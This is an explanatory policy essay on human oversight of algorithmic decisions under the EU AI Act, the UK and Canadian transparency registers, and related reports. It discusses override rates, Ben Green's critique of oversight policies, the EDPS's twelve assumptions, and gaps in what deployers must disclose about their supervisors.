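An applicant who is refused a loan can use *Article 86* to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, so it still applies when a loan officer is involved. Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply in that case, because it covers only solely automated decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision. But the bank could reply that a trained officer considered the score as one factor, which could be accurate even if the officer spent only two seconds on the file.

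### The new dates and the missing standards

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before they were due to start.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
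| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 keeps its original date because the Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date, as a timeline by the think tank FPF (2026) confirms. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that an applicant does not have this right. A court may have to settle the question.

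The rules leave a bigger gap for older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. A model counts as already on the market if its first unit went on sale before that date. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have none of these duties, as long as the developer had sold the same design before December 2027. Public authorities do not get this permanent exemption.

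The EU's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. Standards turn legal requirements into concrete processes, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes the standard on oversight may in practice decide what "effectively overseen" means. The standard could use a checklist or an empirical test, the two options that Langer, Lazar and Baum compared. In July 2026 the EU still described the standards as delayed. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, already offers a guideline on human oversight.

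The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies that develop or use AI must now take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires supervisors of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

### Public registers in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada both require parts of government to publish information about their automated tools, including what people do with the output.

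The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records of algorithmic tools. Central government departments have to complete a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Departments use it to describe how the tool fits into the decision, what information it gives the decision-maker, what people decide and review, what training they need, and how somebody can appeal. A department could answer the question about review by writing that a caseworker makes the final decision. The template has no question about how often caseworkers disagree with the tool, or whether they are right when they do.

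Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire whose score places a system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. The questionnaire also asks whether people can override the system and whether the department logs those overrides. It doesn't ask for the override rate, though a department that answers yes to both questions could easily publish it.

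A British record is probably more useful for understanding one tool, because officials describe the process in their own words. Canada's fixed questions make it easier to compare many tools, and the answers affect what the department may do. Neither scheme covers private companies, so a bank or an insurer like Cigna would not have to file anything.

### What two override rates reveal

Override rates from two European government systems show what a department would reveal by publishing its own. From 2014, Polish jobcentres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but reportedly did so in only about 0.5% of cases. Poland has since abandoned the system. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, and officers reportedly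 depart from its score in about 5% of cases.

An override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors the supervisors can have caught, because they can't correct an output without changing it:

highest possible hit rate = override rate ÷ error rate

Suppose the Polish software put 50 of every 1,000 people in the wrong profile. Clerks would change five profiles, so they could correct at most 10% of the errors. If the software put only five people in the wrong profile, the same five changes could correct every error. In Spain, officers would change 50 scores in 1,000. If 100 scores were wrong, officers could correct at most half.

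The real hit rates could be far below these limits, since some changes will have replaced a correct output with a wrong one. The Spanish rate may be ten times the Polish one because VioGén is wrong more often, or because the police act on smaller doubts when a mistake could be fatal. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much Spanish police and Polish clerks differ in care.

A single rate also combines increases and decreases in risk scores. Raising a woman's score can bring her more protection, while lowering it can take protection away, so a police force whose rules allow both should publish the two rates separately. The most useful evidence about unchanged scores is what happened later. If women whose low scores were left unchanged were often attacked again, officers had left many wrong scores in place.

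### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies follow them. In a 2022 paper, Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the main finding was that the policies often assume people can reliably do things that the evidence suggests they can't.

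Green argues that weak human oversight can leave people worse off than if nobody had offered it. Promising that a human will check a controversial algorithm makes it easier to accept, so an agency may adopt a system that the public would otherwise have rejected. The human may then miss the system's errors, and the frontline worker may get the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

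One reply accepts much of the criticism but proposes an institutional remedy. Johann Laux, whose 2024 paper Crick also discusses, calls for "institutionalised distrust", in which an organisation doesn't assume its supervisors are competent or well motivated and builds checks around them. These checks could make an individual supervisor's weaknesses less important, but an agency would still need evidence that they work.

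Crootof and colleagues' list of nine roles suggests another reply. If a person is there to explain a decision or to treat someone with dignity, they could fail a test of how many errors they catch even though catching errors wasn't their job. But this reply doesn't help an agency that has promised the public it will correct errors.

The hardest problem for Green's proposal is that an agency can't measure how supervisors behave in ordinary work before that work begins. Radiologists missed far more cancers in their normal workload than in an announced test, so a good result before adoption could overstate how well supervisors will perform. Utah's phased pilot with Doctronic shows how to address this, because the state keeps full human review while it gathers evidence. Adding seeded errors to the first phase would bring such a pilot much closer to what Green wants.

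An agency also needs a standard for judging whether human oversight works. In Michigan, the fraud findings that a human had reviewed were wrong much less often than those MiDAS made alone, but nearly half were still wrong. The review would have looked like a success if it had been compared only with MiDAS working alone. The comparison should also include the process the algorithm would replace, which may make many mistakes too.

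### Twelve assumptions and a parliamentary report

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, listed twelve overly optimistic assumptions about human oversight in 2025. The first two concern the system, the next seven its interaction with people, and the last three the people themselves:

1. The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected.
2. It will hand unusual cases to a human.
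3. Automation doesn't influence human judgment.
4. A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it.
5. Supervisors have the authority to decide.
6. Humans and machines work better together.
7. Supervisors have suitable ways to override the system.
8. Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
9. Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.
10. Supervisors know what to do.
11. They are able to do it.
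12. They have fitting intentions.

The EDPS illustrates the fifth with Britain's exam grades in 2020. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. For the third, the EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate.

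Parts of the AI Act rest on assumptions in this list. Article 14 relies on oversight to reduce the risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, which is close to the ninth assumption. Article 13's help with interpreting outputs depends on the eighth. The EDPS still recommends making a system's decisions explainable, but says deployers shouldn't take the benefit for granted. It suggests auditing decisions, checking samples, giving supervisors enough time, and collecting feedback from the people affected.

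The EDPS also defines "meaningful" oversight more strictly than the legal tests in the section on Uber and Ola. Oversight must improve the quality of the decisions, which a deployer can't show without measuring that quality.

The UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reaches a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, which calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick reports that the committee considers the "mere presence" of a human in the loop insufficient. It wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have the time and power to act on that view. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the department that includes the publisher of the UK's transparency standard.

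The committee also thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. This affects oversight because a deployer's supervisors depend on what the developer has built and explained. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, says people should know when AI is being used in decisions that affect them. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

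### Where the rules leave gaps

The table below compares the disclosures these rules require about the human's involvement, any AI help the supervisor gets, and the supervisor's tested performance.

| Rule, and who gets the information | Human involvement | AI assistance to the supervisor | Tested performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: the deployer, and usually the public for Annex III systems | The oversight measures | Partly: tools for interpreting outputs | Empty: the software's accuracy only |
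| AI Act, Article 26: affected people | Empty: only that a high-risk system is in use | Empty | Empty |
| AI Act, Article 27: the regulator, plus a public summary from public authorities | How the deployer will carry out oversight | Empty | Empty |
| AI Act, Article 86: an affected person who asks | Partly: the AI system's role in the decision | Empty | Empty |
| UK transparency standard: the public | What people decide and review | Partly: what the tool shows the decision-maker | Empty: the software's performance only |
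| Canada's impact assessment: the public | Whether a human decides and can override | Empty | Empty: only whether overrides are logged |

The last column is empty in all six rows because no rule requires a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for supervisors. The middle column is empty in four rows, and its two partial entries cover what the main system shows the supervisor. They would probably not cover a second AI that filters the cases or recommends a verdict.

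Some supervisors also use AI without telling their employer. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. They were helping to train a model, not supervising live decisions, but a tired supervisor could do the same. A deployer asked whether its supervisors use AI might therefore answer honestly and still be wrong.

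### Objections to wider disclosure

Filling the empty cells would cost money, and the EU has just delayed and softened parts of the AI Act, partly because companies found compliance too burdensome. Much of the information about human involvement and AI assistance is cheap to provide, because deployers already know how they have arranged the work. Testing supervisors costs more. Forty seeded cases at ten minutes each take less than seven hours of a supervisor's time, but experts must also prepare realistic errors and ensure that none takes effect. The expense would be modest for a national insurer but serious for a small clinic. Regulators could limit the duty to decisions that can do serious harm, or let small deployers that use the same system share a test.

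Companies may also claim that the figures are trade secrets. This objection is weaker here than for source code or the exact weights in a credit score, because a supervisor's hit rate shows very little about how a model works. It is stronger where the figures would reveal how often the software fails, which was Waymo's concern about its rate of requests for help. In that situation, a company could show the figures to a regulator or court first, as the EU's Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

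Disclosure can help people cheat. If a platform announces that its staff review only payments above €500, fraudsters will keep theirs at €499. The platform can instead publish the share of cases its staff review and give the threshold only to the regulator. Deployers could also cheat by seeding errors that are easy to spot, so an outside auditor should choose at least some of the errors. A law that required deployers to disclose only an override rate would encourage random rejections, so it should also require the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

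Supervisors have a fair claim to privacy, since future employers could see a published score. Publishing team averages solves most of this problem, but in a team of two, each member could work out the other's result. A small deployer could combine several years of results, or report them only to the regulator.

Most people don't read notices. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people became harder to persuade when they saw the chatbot's instructions as well as an AI label, so a notice can affect readers if it contains something they didn't know. Detailed figures on supervisors will mostly interest regulators, journalists and patients' groups, who can put pressure on a deployer even if its customers never read them. Someone who has just been refused a loan or a medical claim has a much stronger reason to read, so the refusal letter is a better place than the company's website to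 state whether a person opened their file.
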